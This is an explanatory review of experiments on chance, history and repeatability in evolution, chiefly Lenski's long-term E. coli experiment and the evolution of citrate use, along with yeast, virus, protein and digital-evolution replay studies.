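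Lenski and colleagues report that very few mutations are identical between populations, even in genes where most or all of the populations have acquired a beneficial mutation. In some of these genes, one population has an inserted mobile element while others have single-letter changes. This suggests that the benefit came from disabling or weakening the gene, which later experiments confirmed in several cases. Many different mutations can disable or weaken a gene, so two populations can easily undergo the same functional change without sharing a mutation.

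Good, McDonald and colleagues sequenced all twelve populations at intervals of 500 generations for *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations* (2017). They found evidence that selection favors mutations in different genes at different times, partly because a mutation's effect depends on the mutations a population already has (epistasis).

In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce and colleagues (2024) inserted pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of the ancestor and of bacteria from later in the experiment, disrupting different genes in different cells. They then measured how well the mutants competed. The proportion of harmful insertions changed little over 50,000 generations. Beneficial insertions became much rarer and their effects smaller, which fits the slowing rise in fitness.

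Couce and colleagues also found that the set of beneficial insertions changed quickly. Many of the genes involved were still predictable, because disabling a gene remained a common way to gain fitness. Some genes became essential for survival and others stopped being essential, often in parallel in separate populations. But inserting DNA usually disables a gene, so the method reveals little about mutations that subtly adjust what a gene does.

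### Lineages that live side by side

Lenski took precautions to keep the ecology simple, but N’Guessan and colleagues found lineages coexisting for long periods in nine of the twelve populations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports that in some of these, two or more lineages have lived together for over 10,000 generations while new mutations kept spreading within each. If the lineages were only competing for the same glucose, one would probably have displaced the other much sooner, so they more likely use the flask in different ways. Experiments on Ara−2 support this explanation, because each of its two lineages had an advantage when it was rare.

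In the population Ara−1, two lineages coexisted for several thousand generations, held in balance by frequency-dependent selection, before one died out. Maddamsetti, Lenski and Barrick (2015), in *Adaptation, Clonal Interference, and Frequency-Dependent Interactions in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, reconstructed the population's first 20,000 generations by following 42 mutations through its frozen samples.

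The fitness curves barely show any of this, because the advantage of being rare is usually small compared with the gain over the ancestor. A population with two lineages can therefore follow much the same curve as a population with one. Coexistence is fairly repeatable, since it arose in most of the populations, but its timing and duration varied.

### Equal in glucose, unequal elsewhere

Selection in the flasks acts on growth in one medium. Two mutations that are equally useful there can both spread, even if one harms growth on another nutrient. Measuring fitness only in glucose would therefore miss some of the ways the populations have diverged.

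Travisano and Lenski (1996), in *Targets of selection and the specificity of adaptation*, tested for such differences after 2,000 generations. They competed one representative genotype from each of the twelve populations against the ancestor in glucose and in eleven other media, each with a different single nutrient. They then grouped the nutrients by how the cell takes them up.

All twelve genotypes had gained similar amounts of fitness in glucose. They had also improved in parallel on nutrients that enter the cell by the same mechanisms as glucose. On nutrients that enter by other mechanisms, they showed little or no consistent improvement and varied much more. Across all the media, the twelve fell into at least six distinct types. Travisano and Lenski concluded that the populations had adapted to glucose through similar but not identical changes in how they transport it across the cell's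 membranes.

The populations had essentially the same ancestor, environment and measured success in that environment, so their differences on other nutrients must have come from the particular mutations each acquired. A single genotype may not represent its whole population, though, and 2,000 generations is now a small part of the experiment. The mutations' side effects were also partly predictable, since performance carried over to nutrients the cell handles the same way as glucose.

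Temperature experiments have revealed another regular side effect. *Experimental Evolution in Tetrahymena* describes how Tarkington and Zufall kept populations of this single-celled organism at two temperatures for 6,500 generations. Populations from the hotter environment improved more in the colder one than populations from the colder environment did in the hotter one, and experiments with *E. coli* have found the same asymmetry. But the growth rate of *Tetrahymena* appeared to level off after about 3,000 generations, while fitness in Lenski's populations kept rising, so continued improvement may not be a general rule.

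### Two yeasts in the same conditions

The twelve populations share an ancestor, so comparing them with each other can't show which of their similarities depend on it. N’Guessan and colleagues compared two yeasts that are only distantly related, the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe* and the budding yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but those genes are in a different order along the chromosomes.

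A fission yeast experiment began with fifteen populations founded from one strain. Five were lost to contamination and pipetting errors, and the other ten evolved for 10,000 generations. The conditions matched those of an earlier budding yeast experiment. The cultures grew in a rich, sugary medium in covered plates without shaking, so oxygen was scarce. Each day they were diluted 1,024-fold, which allows ten generations of regrowth.

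All ten fission yeast populations became fitter than their ancestor, but they gained less than budding yeast had in the same environment. The fission yeast ancestor was much less fit there than the budding yeast ancestor, so the smaller gains were not due to fission yeast starting out well adapted. N'Guessan and colleagues suggest that budding yeast had more ways to improve because it is better at living without oxygen.

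Within each species, populations acquired mutations in some of the same genes, but the kinds of genes clearly differed between the species. In fission yeast, 19 genes acquired mutations in at least two of the ten populations, and most of these genes help the cell respond to a shortage of oxygen. In the earlier budding yeast experiment, 189 genes had mutations in at least six populations. These genes were disproportionately involved in making adenine (one of the building blocks of DNA), in mating, and in restraining a signalling pathway called Ras. The two counts are not comparable, because the budding yeast experiment had many more populations and used a different threshold.

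The most common adaptation in fission yeast was a change in how the cells process carbon, which made them less dependent on oxygen. It appeared mainly in gene activity and much less in repeated mutations to the same genes, so biologists who looked only for recurring mutations would have missed most of the repetition. Wild fission yeast populations have evolved similar changes, but the laboratory populations of budding yeast had not.

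N'Guessan and colleagues propose that evolutionary history contributes to the difference between the species, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect. The same plates may also have imposed different selection pressures on the two species. For example, fission yeast, unlike budding yeast, cannot survive losing its mitochondrial DNA, so a lack of oxygen is probably a more serious problem for fission yeast.

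Some results from *E. coli* may not generalize to other species. Mutators and stable coexistence are common in Lenski's populations, but neither has appeared in laboratory evolution experiments with budding yeast in standard media. Researchers have produced both in budding yeast by genetic engineering, so the species is capable of them.

### Bacteria that run out of food

Separate populations can acquire exactly the same mutations. Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) reported this in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, which describes an experiment that began in July 2015. They put *E. coli* into five flasks of rich medium and never fed them again. The bacteria grew for a day and then died off rapidly. The survivors and their descendants have lived ever since by recycling the remains of dead cells.

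Over the first six years, Zion and colleagues sequenced 637 clones. After excluding the mutators, they found that about 88.5% of the remaining mutations fell in 265 stretches of DNA that had mutated in at least two of the five populations. Those stretches make up only about 5.7% of the genome.

More than 90% of the clones carried a mutation in one of two genes for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. Different populations often had exactly the same mutation. One such mutation appeared early in all five flasks and was undetectable in all of them by day 127. Another appeared in all five and remained common in the three populations that mutators did not take over. The sequence of events was therefore also partly repeatable.

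One likely reason for the contrast with Lenski's populations is that cells cannot live without RNA polymerase. Few changes to it can be both tolerable and useful, whereas almost any damaging mutation will disable a gene the cell can do without.

Zion and colleagues also looked for mutations that depended on earlier ones. They compared 18 lineages from the five populations to see whether mutations in any two genes, or other stretches of DNA, tended to occur together. They found 351 reliably associated pairs, involving about a third of the stretches that had mutated repeatedly. In 294 of these pairs, the order in which the mutations appeared suggested which depended on the other.

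Even with this dependence, evolution in these flasks could be repeatable. Many of the early mutations arose in more than one population, so mutations that depended on them could too.

The associations do not prove that one mutation made another useful. Only about a fifth of the pairs had a known functional relationship, though this was more than expected by chance, and 18 lineages is a small sample for testing so many pairs. A direct test would restart evolution from points before and after the earlier mutation and compare how often the later one appears.

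## Why did only one of the twelve populations evolve growth on citrate?

The medium in Lenski's experiment has contained citrate as well as glucose from the first day, with about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can break citrate down once it is inside the cell, but when oxygen is present, as it is in the flasks, the bacterium doesn't make the protein that would carry citrate in. Microbiologists have long treated this inability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen as one of the traits that define the species.

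The medium contains so much citrate largely by accident. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) traces the recipe to the 1940s, when the microbiologist Bernard Davis found that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria in his experiments. Citrate also helps *E. coli* take up iron, but far less would be enough for that. Later laboratories adopted the recipe without changing the amount of citrate.

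In January 2003, at about 33,000 generations, a researcher noticed that the population called Ara−3 was cloudier than the others. Extra cloudiness had always meant contamination, so researchers discarded the culture and restarted the population from its latest frozen sample. Within three weeks it was cloudy again. Tests showed that the bacteria were growing on citrate, and DNA sequencing later confirmed that they carried mutations found only in Ara−3. The oldest citrate user found in the frozen samples dates from generation 31,500. It grew very weakly on citrate, but its more efficient descendants became the majority after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold.

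*Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the other eleven populations had evolved growth on citrate after 70,000 generations.

### Restarting evolution from the freezer

Two explanations could account for why only one of the twelve populations, Ara−3, evolved growth on citrate, and only after some 15 years. Growth on citrate might require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time. Or Ara−3 might have acquired earlier mutations that made the ability more likely to evolve without producing it themselves, which biologists call potentiating mutations.

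We would expect very few populations to evolve growth on citrate under either explanation, so counting them can't show which is right. Comparing how often bacteria from different generations give rise to citrate users can help distinguish the two. If the mutation was merely rare, the original ancestor should produce them as often as a bacterium from generation 30,000. If history mattered, later bacteria should produce them more often.

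In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by reviving frozen bacteria and letting them evolve again. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, they started from 12 points in the population's history, let the bacteria evolve for thousands of generations, and also spread them on plates where citrate was the only food. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes three replay experiments, which all showed the same pattern.

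Across these experiments, the researchers tested 270 clones, each grown from a single cell. Thirteen of the clones produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 dated from generation 20,000 or later, and most of the mutants came from clones from generation 27,000 or later.

The early bacteria had plenty of opportunity to evolve growth on citrate. Of the roughly 40 trillion cells Blount tested, 8.4 trillion came from the ancestor and another 9 trillion from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. If every cell had been equally likely to produce a citrate user, these early bacteria should have produced about seven of the 17 mutants, but they produced none. On these rough figures, the probability of this happening by chance is below one in a thousand, even if we count only the 13 clones to avoid counting related mutants twice.

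The absence of mutants also limits how often the ancestor can produce them. If the ancestor becomes a citrate user at a rate μ per cell, the probability of seeing no mutants among N cells is about:

P(none) = e^(−μN)

For 8.4 trillion cells, this probability falls to 5% when μ is about 3.6 in 10 trillion. Blount and colleagues give this value as the upper bound on the ancestor's rate, but the true rate could be much lower.

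The replays therefore favour the second explanation, but the trait still seems hard to evolve from any starting point. Only about one in sixteen of the later clones produced a citrate user. Potentiation raised a rate that had been too low to measure, but the rate remained very low, so the outcome depended on both history and luck.

### How the bacteria gained the ability

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, divide the innovation into three stages. Potentiation made the trait accessible, actualization produced it in a weak form, and refinement made it effective. They sequenced 29 clones from Ara−3 to find the mutations responsible.

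The second stage is the best understood. *E. coli* already had a gene, *citT*, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it normally uses the gene only when oxygen is absent. Whether a cell uses a gene depends largely on the gene's promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of the gene where the cell begins copying it. In Ara−3, a mutation duplicated a segment of DNA containing *citT*, leaving the two copies of the segment end to end. This placed one copy of *citT* behind the promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*, which is active in oxygen. The bacteria could then make the protein in the flask, where oxygen was present.

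To check this, the researchers put the *rnk* promoter in front of *citT* in a clone from generation 32,000 that could not use citrate. The clone could then grow on citrate, but very poorly. It took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start, while cultures in the main experiment are transferred every day. Even so, it had a 1% fitness advantage over its parent.

Refinement had to overcome a weakness in the transporter, which sends out a smaller molecule that the cell could have used, such as succinate, for each citrate molecule it brings in. Quandt, Deatherage and colleagues (2014) found that a mutation increasing the activity of another gene, *dctA*, greatly improved growth on citrate. The protein made from *dctA* brings succinate back into the cell, which can then exchange it for more citrate. Strains with only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations used citrate fully.

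Blount and colleagues had given *dctA* a smaller role in 2012. Of two clones from generation 33,000, one had the *dctA* mutation, but the other lacked it and grew better on citrate. Blount and colleagues attributed the population's expansion to extra copies of the rearranged *citT* segment, and showed that adding many copies to a clone was enough to produce strong growth. So there may have been more than one way to refine the trait, and Quandt and colleagues allow for mutations equivalent to the one in *dctA*.

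Potentiation was harder to trace because the mutations involved had no visible effect that researchers could look for. Ara−3 had split into three long-lived lineages well before growth on citrate appeared. In the replays, citrate users arose from 8 of 37 clones from the lineage that had originally evolved the trait, but from only 2 of 97 and 2 of 55 clones from the other two. Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one before the lineages separated and another in the successful lineage.

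These mutations might have made the duplication itself more likely, for instance by rearranging the DNA around *citT*. Or, through epistasis, they might have made an active *citT* more useful to the cell. To find out which, the researchers gave many copies of the rearranged segment to the ancestor and to one clone from each of the three lineages. All four then grew on citrate, but only the clone from the successful lineage grew well and consistently. This supports epistasis, since all four had received the same finished rearrangement.

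The mutants from the replays also suggest that potentiation did not work by making one particular duplication easy. If it had, the same duplication should have kept appearing. Blount and colleagues examined 19 of the mutants and found a mutation affecting *citT* in every one. Eight had duplications similar to the original, but no two had the same boundaries. In six, a mobile piece of DNA carrying its own promoter had inserted itself near the gene. One had a large inversion and another a deletion. The replays mostly reached the same trait through different mutations affecting the same gene, as the twelve populations often did when adapting to glucose.

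Blount and colleagues could not rule out that an earlier mutation also made rearrangements of all kinds more common. A general rise in the mutation rate is a less likely cause, because the DNA repair defect that made Ara−3 a mutator appeared in the citrate users only after they had evolved.

### A step that was harmful for thousands of generations

Quandt and colleagues' two-mutation strains complicated the case for epistasis. If the mutations affecting *citT* and *dctA* are enough for full use of citrate, the finished trait does not need the earlier mutations. Those mutations may have allowed the first weak citrate users to survive until one of them acquired the second mutation.

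Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* by inserting one active copy of *citT* into clones from different points in the population's first 31,500 generations. Each altered clone then competed against a matching clone without the active gene. The table shows the results along the lineage that led to the citrate users.

| Clones from the lineage | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% interval |
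|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and other early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| About 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step towards using citrate was probably slightly beneficial on the first day of the experiment, although the effect in the ancestor was near the method's detection limit. It then became harmful and stayed harmful for thousands of generations. Active *citT* reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 additional clones that Leon and colleagues tested, including some from side branches, and by more than 20% in five of them. They examined two of the worst cases and found that the bacteria took much longer to start growing.

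Even when the step was beneficial, it had to compete with other improvements. Because the bacteria do not exchange genes, a lineage with a small advantage usually dies out if another lineage acquires a larger one. Early in the experiment, many mutations that improved growth on glucose raised fitness more than active *citT* did. By about 29,000 generations, adaptation had slowed enough that an advantage of 2.4% was among the largest available, so a weak citrate user had a realistic chance of surviving until another mutation refined its use of citrate.

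Leon and colleagues also tested whether other bacteria in the flask had made the step more useful. They repeated the competition with the two strains making up only 1% of a mixed population from generation 31,000. The advantage of active *citT* was 0.9%, no larger than in the ordinary competition, so the result did not support this explanation.

One potentiating mutation that is known in some detail lies in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that processes citrate and related compounds. The mutation improves growth on acetate, a waste product that the bacteria release as they consume glucose, so selection could favour it before any cell could use citrate. When the researchers removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user, the *citT* duplication became highly harmful. Later, after the bacteria had become efficient at using citrate, the same *gltA* mutation was harmful, and further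 mutations in the gene more than reversed its effect.

This may help explain why the other eleven populations have not evolved growth on citrate. All twelve acquired mutations in a gene called *nadR*, and Leon and colleagues suspect that the mutation in Ara−3 made active *citT* harmful there. If so, active *citT* may have become harmful in other populations too. By 50,000 generations, *gltA* mutations had persisted in only one of the other populations that kept the original low mutation rate. But Leon and colleagues have not shown that *nadR* was responsible, and they think that citrate users could still evolve in the other populations.

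Their results also raise the possibility that the ancestor, which produced no detectable citrate users in the replays, did produce cells with an active *citT* that grew too poorly on citrate to be noticed. The replays therefore show that visible citrate users arose more often from later bacteria, but not that the underlying mutation did.

### Citrate users within weeks

In 2016, Van Hofwegen and colleagues challenged the importance of this long history by quickly obtaining citrate users under direct selection, in which the ability to grow on citrate determines which bacteria multiply. That year, Roth and Maisnier-Patin asked whether the delay in Lenski's experiment was due to historical contingency or intermittent selection for citrate use. Lenski's bacteria get fresh glucose every day, so a weak ability to use citrate helps them only a little.

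Leon and colleagues accept that the trait can evolve much faster under other conditions. They report that experiments under those conditions have produced efficient citrate users in less than a week to eight weeks, compared with about 15 years in Lenski's experiment. Where researchers identified the mutations, these activated *citT* and *dctA*, as in Ara−3.

They reply that the faster experiments remove the obstacles that made history matter. In those experiments, the bacteria go without other food for days or weeks. A cell that starts growing late still outcompetes one that cannot grow, so active *citT* should be an advantage whatever other mutations the cell carries. It also no longer competes with mutations that improve growth on glucose. In Lenski's flasks, by contrast, the bacteria spend only about 16 to 18 hours of each day without growing, and a slow start after the next transfer puts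 a cell at a disadvantage. Blount and colleagues in Lenski's own group gave a similar account in 2020, attributing the innovation partly to the *gltA* mutation and partly to the decline in competition.

The challenge refutes the strong claim that *E. coli* needs tens of thousands of generations of preparation before it can evolve efficient growth on citrate in oxygen. Intermittent selection is also a good explanation for the long delay, but it doesn't by itself explain why early and late bacteria differed in the replays, or why active *citT* helped some clones and harmed others under the same daily routine. Those differences came from mutations the bacteria already carried.

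Both sets of results can therefore be right. In the glucose flasks, the evolution of citrate use depended heavily on earlier mutations and on the strength of competition, but it depended on them much less under prolonged starvation with citrate available. An outcome that is contingent under one selection regime can be repeatable under another.

Replays can also test explanations of later events. After the citrate users took over Ara−3, bacteria that could not use citrate survived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations and then died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that a fitter type of citrate user had driven them to extinction. They restarted the population from two frozen samples, one taken within 500 generations of the extinction and the other several thousand generations earlier, and ran 20 replays from each for 500 generations. The bacteria that could not use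 citrate survived in all 40 replays. They could also reinvade the population as it existed after their extinction. They had been too numerous for drift to be a likely cause, so Turner and colleagues concluded that a rare, accidental disturbance in the experimental conditions had probably killed them.

### Replays on a computer

Computer scientists can run the same kind of experiment with evolving programs, at much finer resolution. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, August 2026) describes a method for doing this. It defines a population's potential at a given moment as the percentage of replays from that moment that reach a chosen outcome. A sudden rise in potential reveals a potentiating event, even if nothing else about the population seems to have changed.

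For their demonstration, they evolved populations of 500 short programs for 200 generations. Each program had to classify a whole number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. Mutations altered, inserted, deleted or duplicated instructions, and selection used 100 training examples. A program counted as a solution only if it also classified 1,000 further examples correctly.

Of 1,000 populations started from random programs, only three produced a solution. More than half got stuck with a best score of exactly 75%. Ferguson and Lalejini reproduced the three successful runs exactly by reusing their random seeds, this time saving the whole population at every generation. They then ran 100 replays with new seeds from each generation up to the one where the solution appeared. Each replay stopped at generation 200, so it had only as much time as the original population had left.

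In the first population, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of success did not increase substantially. The most important change came at generation 39, when the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57 nearly every replay succeeded, although the original population did not find the solution until generation 75.

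In the second population, potential rose from 5% to 62% at generation 93, just as the best score rose from 75% to 76%. The third population got past the 75% barrier without becoming more likely to succeed, and at times its potential fell substantially. Success became likely only at generation 170, shortly before the end, through the same event that produced the solution.

A mutation that lowers fitness can even raise potential. In an earlier experiment that Ferguson and Lalejini describe, one harmful mutation made digital organisms 64 percentage points more likely to evolve associative learning. The mutation that produced the learning came 26 steps later in the lineage.

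Replays show when potential changed but not why. In the second population, the dominant lineage had acquired two mutations at the critical generation, and replays with each mutation separately would be needed to tell which one mattered. In the first, the dominant lineage had not changed at generation 39, so something else in the population must have been responsible, unless the estimate was misleading. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a jump from 1% to 40%, but with 100 replays per generation, an estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

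The method also takes a lot of computation. The three short runs required more than 36,000 replays, so it can't guide a search in progress. It needs at least one success to study, because if every replay fails, the measured potential is zero throughout. Laboratory biologists face tighter limits, since they can restart only from the samples they froze. The 2008 citrate replays ran for roughly 3,700 generations, far fewer than the original population took to evolve growth on citrate. Ferguson and Lalejini leave open whether an event that potentiates success in one population would do the same in another.

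## Do populations with different pasts reach the same result under the same selection?

The citrate replays compared bacteria from different points in the history of one population. To test the effect of history more broadly, biologists take populations that have already diverged, move them to the same new environment and let them evolve. If the populations become alike, selection has overridden their different pasts. Blount and colleagues call this a historical-difference experiment, and 14 of the 51 studies they surveyed used some version of it. The populations may have diverged by chance in one laboratory environment, by adapting to different laboratory environments, or in the wild.

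These experiments test for contingency in the sense of causal dependence, but unpredictability can make the results hard to interpret. If a biologist starts one population from each of two ancestors and the two end up different, their ancestry may be the reason, but two populations from the same ancestor might have differed just as much. The biologist needs several replicates from each ancestor to tell whether ancestry made a difference.

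### Adaptation, chance and history

Travisano and colleagues (1995) used such a design in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*. They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each clone. The 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations in the same medium, with the sugar maltose instead of glucose.

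Travisano and colleagues divided the outcome into adaptation, chance and history. Adaptation is the change in the average across all the populations. Chance is the spread among replicates that share an ancestor, and history is the spread among the averages for the different ancestors. Researchers could divide the results of neural network training the same way by starting several runs from each of several partly trained networks.

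The numbers in this table are invented to show how the method works.

| Trait | Ancestor | Start | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Fitness | B | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 1.44 |
| Cell size | A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Cell size | B | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.43, an adaptation of 0.53. Replicates of the same ancestor differ by only 0.04, and the gap between the ancestors shrinks from 0.20 to 0.02. Average cell size rises by just 0.25, replicates differ by 0.4, and the gap between the ancestors shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.9.

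Some of the remaining gap may itself be due to chance, because averages of a few replicates would differ slightly even if ancestry had no effect. Statisticians allow for this by comparing variances:

expected variance between ancestor averages = history variance + (chance variance ÷ replicates per ancestor)

For fitness, the variance between the two averages is 0.0002, less than the 0.0004 expected from chance alone, so there is no sign that ancestry mattered. For cell size, the variance is 0.405 and chance accounts for only about 0.04, so nearly all of the difference reflects ancestry. Two ancestors with two replicates each would give very rough estimates, which is why the real experiment used twelve ancestors with three replicates each.

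The twelve clones differed greatly in how well they first grew on maltose, but their descendants rapidly converged in fitness. Cell size was only weakly correlated with fitness, and history and chance affected it more strongly.

Fitness may converge because less fit populations tend to improve faster. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* (Batarseh et al., 2023) describes a yeast experiment with this result, which its researchers explained with a hypothesis called global epistasis. Under this hypothesis, how much a mutation helps depends on how fit the organism already is, regardless of which mutations produced that fitness. Populations could therefore converge in fitness even while acquiring different mutations. Cell size has no similar tendency to converge if large and small cells can be equally fit.

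### Restarting evolution from ancestral proteins

The clones in the maltose experiment had been apart for only 2,000 generations. In *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) studied differences that had built up since before the last common ancestor of all animals. They used the BCL-2 family of proteins, which help control when cells self-destruct. The human family member MCL-1 binds strongly to two partner proteins, BID and NOXA, while another, itself called BCL-2, binds strongly only to BID.

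Xie and colleagues inferred the sequences of extinct members of the family by comparing the proteins of living animals, then synthesised genes for them. The common ancestor of the two human proteins bound both partners, and the line leading to BCL-2 later lost the ability to bind NOXA.

They then chose six proteins as starting points for new evolution. Human MCL-1 and two ancestral proteins bound both partners, and selection favoured variants that kept BID but lost NOXA. Human BCL-2 and two other ancestral proteins bound only BID, and selection favoured variants that also bound NOXA. The researchers put each protein's gene into a virus that infects bacteria and made the virus's ability to produce infectious offspring depend on what the protein bound. Each protein evolved in four replicates for four days, or about 100 rounds of viral replication.

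All 24 populations evolved the required binding, but mostly through different mutations. Across the populations, 100 amino acid changes reached a frequency above 5% in at least one population. Of these, 73 appeared in only one population, and only four arose from more than one starting protein. On average, two populations with the same starting protein differed in 78% of their changes, while two that had different starting proteins but faced the same selection differed in 92%.

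The step from 78% to 92% may understate the importance of history relative to chance, because 78% already leaves little room for a further increase. Xie and colleagues therefore also compared genetic variance, the probability that two randomly drawn copies of a gene differ. Chance increased the variance by an average of 30% over that within a single population. Differences between starting proteins increased it by a further 80%, for a combined increase of about 2.4-fold.

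The effect of history grew steadily with the evolutionary distance between the starting proteins, while the effect of chance stayed about the same. For proteins as far apart as human MCL-1 and BCL-2, Xie and colleagues estimate that history roughly doubled the variance, an effect three times as large as that of chance. When proteins were selected to gain NOXA binding, the two most distant starting points produced 40 changes in total, and only one of these arose from both.

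To find out why, the researchers took the mutations that had worked in one starting protein and put them into another that had faced the same selection. In 11 of 12 cases, the mutations no longer gave the required binding, and the exception involved the two most similar proteins. Earlier changes in the proteins had therefore altered which later mutations would work, even over periods when the proteins' binding stayed the same.

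Chance mattered because each protein could evolve the selected binding in several ways. All four replicates of human MCL-1 acquired the same important mutation, but it weakened binding to NOXA only in combination with other mutations, which differed among replicates.

Xie and colleagues also selected for a function that had never evolved in nature, binding NOXA but not BID. Populations that started from human MCL-1 evolved it easily. Populations that started from two BCL-2 variants, which had evolved in the laboratory to bind the same partners as MCL-1, went extinct under the same selection. These variants could still evolve in other ways, because they lost NOXA binding again under different selection. Two proteins that bind the same partners can therefore differ in what they can evolve next.

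The laboratory experiment selected only for binding, in viruses growing in bacteria. In an animal's cells, these proteins presumably must also meet other requirements, so the experiment may have allowed more solutions than are available in nature. Also, not all of the changes counted were adaptations. The only mutation that appeared in every population under the same selection had no detectable effect on binding.

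### Different routes to the same fitness

Populations that start out identical can acquire different histories during an experiment. In *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021), Karkare, Lai and colleagues studied 24 populations of *E. coli* that had descended from one ancestor and evolved for 8,000 generations with lactose, either as the only sugar or alternating with glucose. A group of genes called the *lac* operon lets the bacteria use lactose. Another gene, *lacI*, makes a repressor that keeps the operon off when there is no lactose.

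Mutations that disable *lacI* leave the operon permanently on, which lets the bacteria start growing sooner on lactose. Such mutations are common, and in the ancestor they raise fitness on lactose by about 8%. Yet 8 of the 24 populations had no detectable *lacI* mutation, and such mutations had completely taken over in only 12.

This was probably not just bad luck. In simulations with populations hundreds of times smaller than the real ones, the mutation still took over in 91.5% of cases. The mutation also arose at least as often in bacteria from the eight populations as in the ancestor. When Karkare and colleagues inserted it into those bacteria, it had no benefit or was harmful, reducing fitness by 7% on average.

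The eight populations had evolved another way to start growing quickly. The ancestor took five hours to start growing on lactose, while evolved bacteria took just under three, whether or not they had the *lacI* mutation. In one population the mutation had already lost its benefit by generation 500, and Karkare and colleagues suspect that an insertion near the gene *uspB* was the cause. A chance difference early on had changed which mutations were useful later, but the two groups had still reached the same fitness.

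Different histories can also lead to different fitness, as Batarseh and colleagues found when they moved heat-adapted *E. coli* into the cold. In an earlier experiment, more than 100 populations had adapted to 42.2 °C over 2,000 generations, mostly through mutations in one of two genes, *rpoB* or *rho*. Batarseh and colleagues chose five clones of each type, founded six populations from each clone and let them evolve at 19 °C for 1,000 generations.

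The descendants of the *rho* clones ended up 6.4% fitter in the cold than the original ancestor, while those of the *rpoB* clones were only 1.0% fitter. The *rpoB* clones had started about 3.6 percentage points behind the *rho* clones, so the gap did not narrow and may have widened. The type of clone explained 10% of the variation in final fitness, and the particular clone explained another 23%, although the second effect was statistically significant only in an analysis that required fewer assumptions about the data.

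The results do not fit global epistasis well. Among the *rpoB* populations, those with less fit founders improved more, as the hypothesis predicts, but the *rho* populations showed no such trend. Seven of the 72 populations, including controls, died out, six of them from two *rpoB* clones, so the fitness comparison leaves out some of the populations that coped worst with the cold.

The populations' histories also affected which genes mutated in the cold. On a scale from 0 (no mutated genes in common) to 1 (all in common), populations from the same type of clone scored 0.18 on average, and populations from different types scored 0.06. These figures cover only mutations that had spread through all or nearly all of a population. With rarer mutations included, the scores were nearly the same (0.39 and 0.37), perhaps because selection had not favoured many of the rarer ones.

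In many experiments, populations' past differences persist more in their genes than in their fitness. Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, took 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to various hosts and transferred them to tobacco. After 15 rounds of infection, a lineage's infectivity before the move no longer predicted its infectivity on three of the four plant species tested. But 68 of the 94 mutations from before the move were still present. The virus's ancestor was probably already adapted to tobacco, which may have made convergence easier.

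Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, found the opposite pattern. They moved 16 *E. coli* populations from four different media into a new one. After 1,000 generations, fitness depended on which medium a population had come from, but the genes that had mutated since the move did not. Populations from acetate became fitter than others that had been about equally fit at the start. But the 16 sequenced genomes contained only 31 new mutations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of history on which genes mutated. The fitness and genetic results are compatible, because mutations in the same gene can have different effects in bacteria that already differ.

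### An early advantage that becomes a trap

A single genetic difference can limit how a population adapts. In *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment*, Patton, Meraz and colleagues (2025) deleted the gene *fimA* from a strain of *E. coli*. The bacteria need this gene to make fimbriae, hair-like structures that help them stick together in a film. In a culture tube, the film forms at the surface, where there is more oxygen, but a well-shaken flask has no such separate habitat.

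Patton and colleagues let 24 populations evolve for 91 days, or about 215 generations. Six populations with the gene and six without it lived in tubes, and six of each lived in flasks. At first, deleting the gene was an advantage in both environments, because fimbriae take a lot of energy to make and the ancestor formed films too weakly to benefit much from them.

By the end, the tube populations without *fimA* averaged a fitness of only 1.04 relative to their own ancestor, within the margin of error of no improvement. The other three groups averaged between 1.29 and 1.40. In the flasks, the two strains evolved in similar ways, including their early mutations, so the deletion limited adaptation only where a film would have been useful.

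The strain without *fimA* started out fitter, but considerable improvement was still possible. In the tubes, populations with the gene overtook even the ancestor of those without it. *E. coli* also has other genes for making sticky structures, most of them normally inactive, but none of the populations without *fimA* regained the ability to form films by switching these on.

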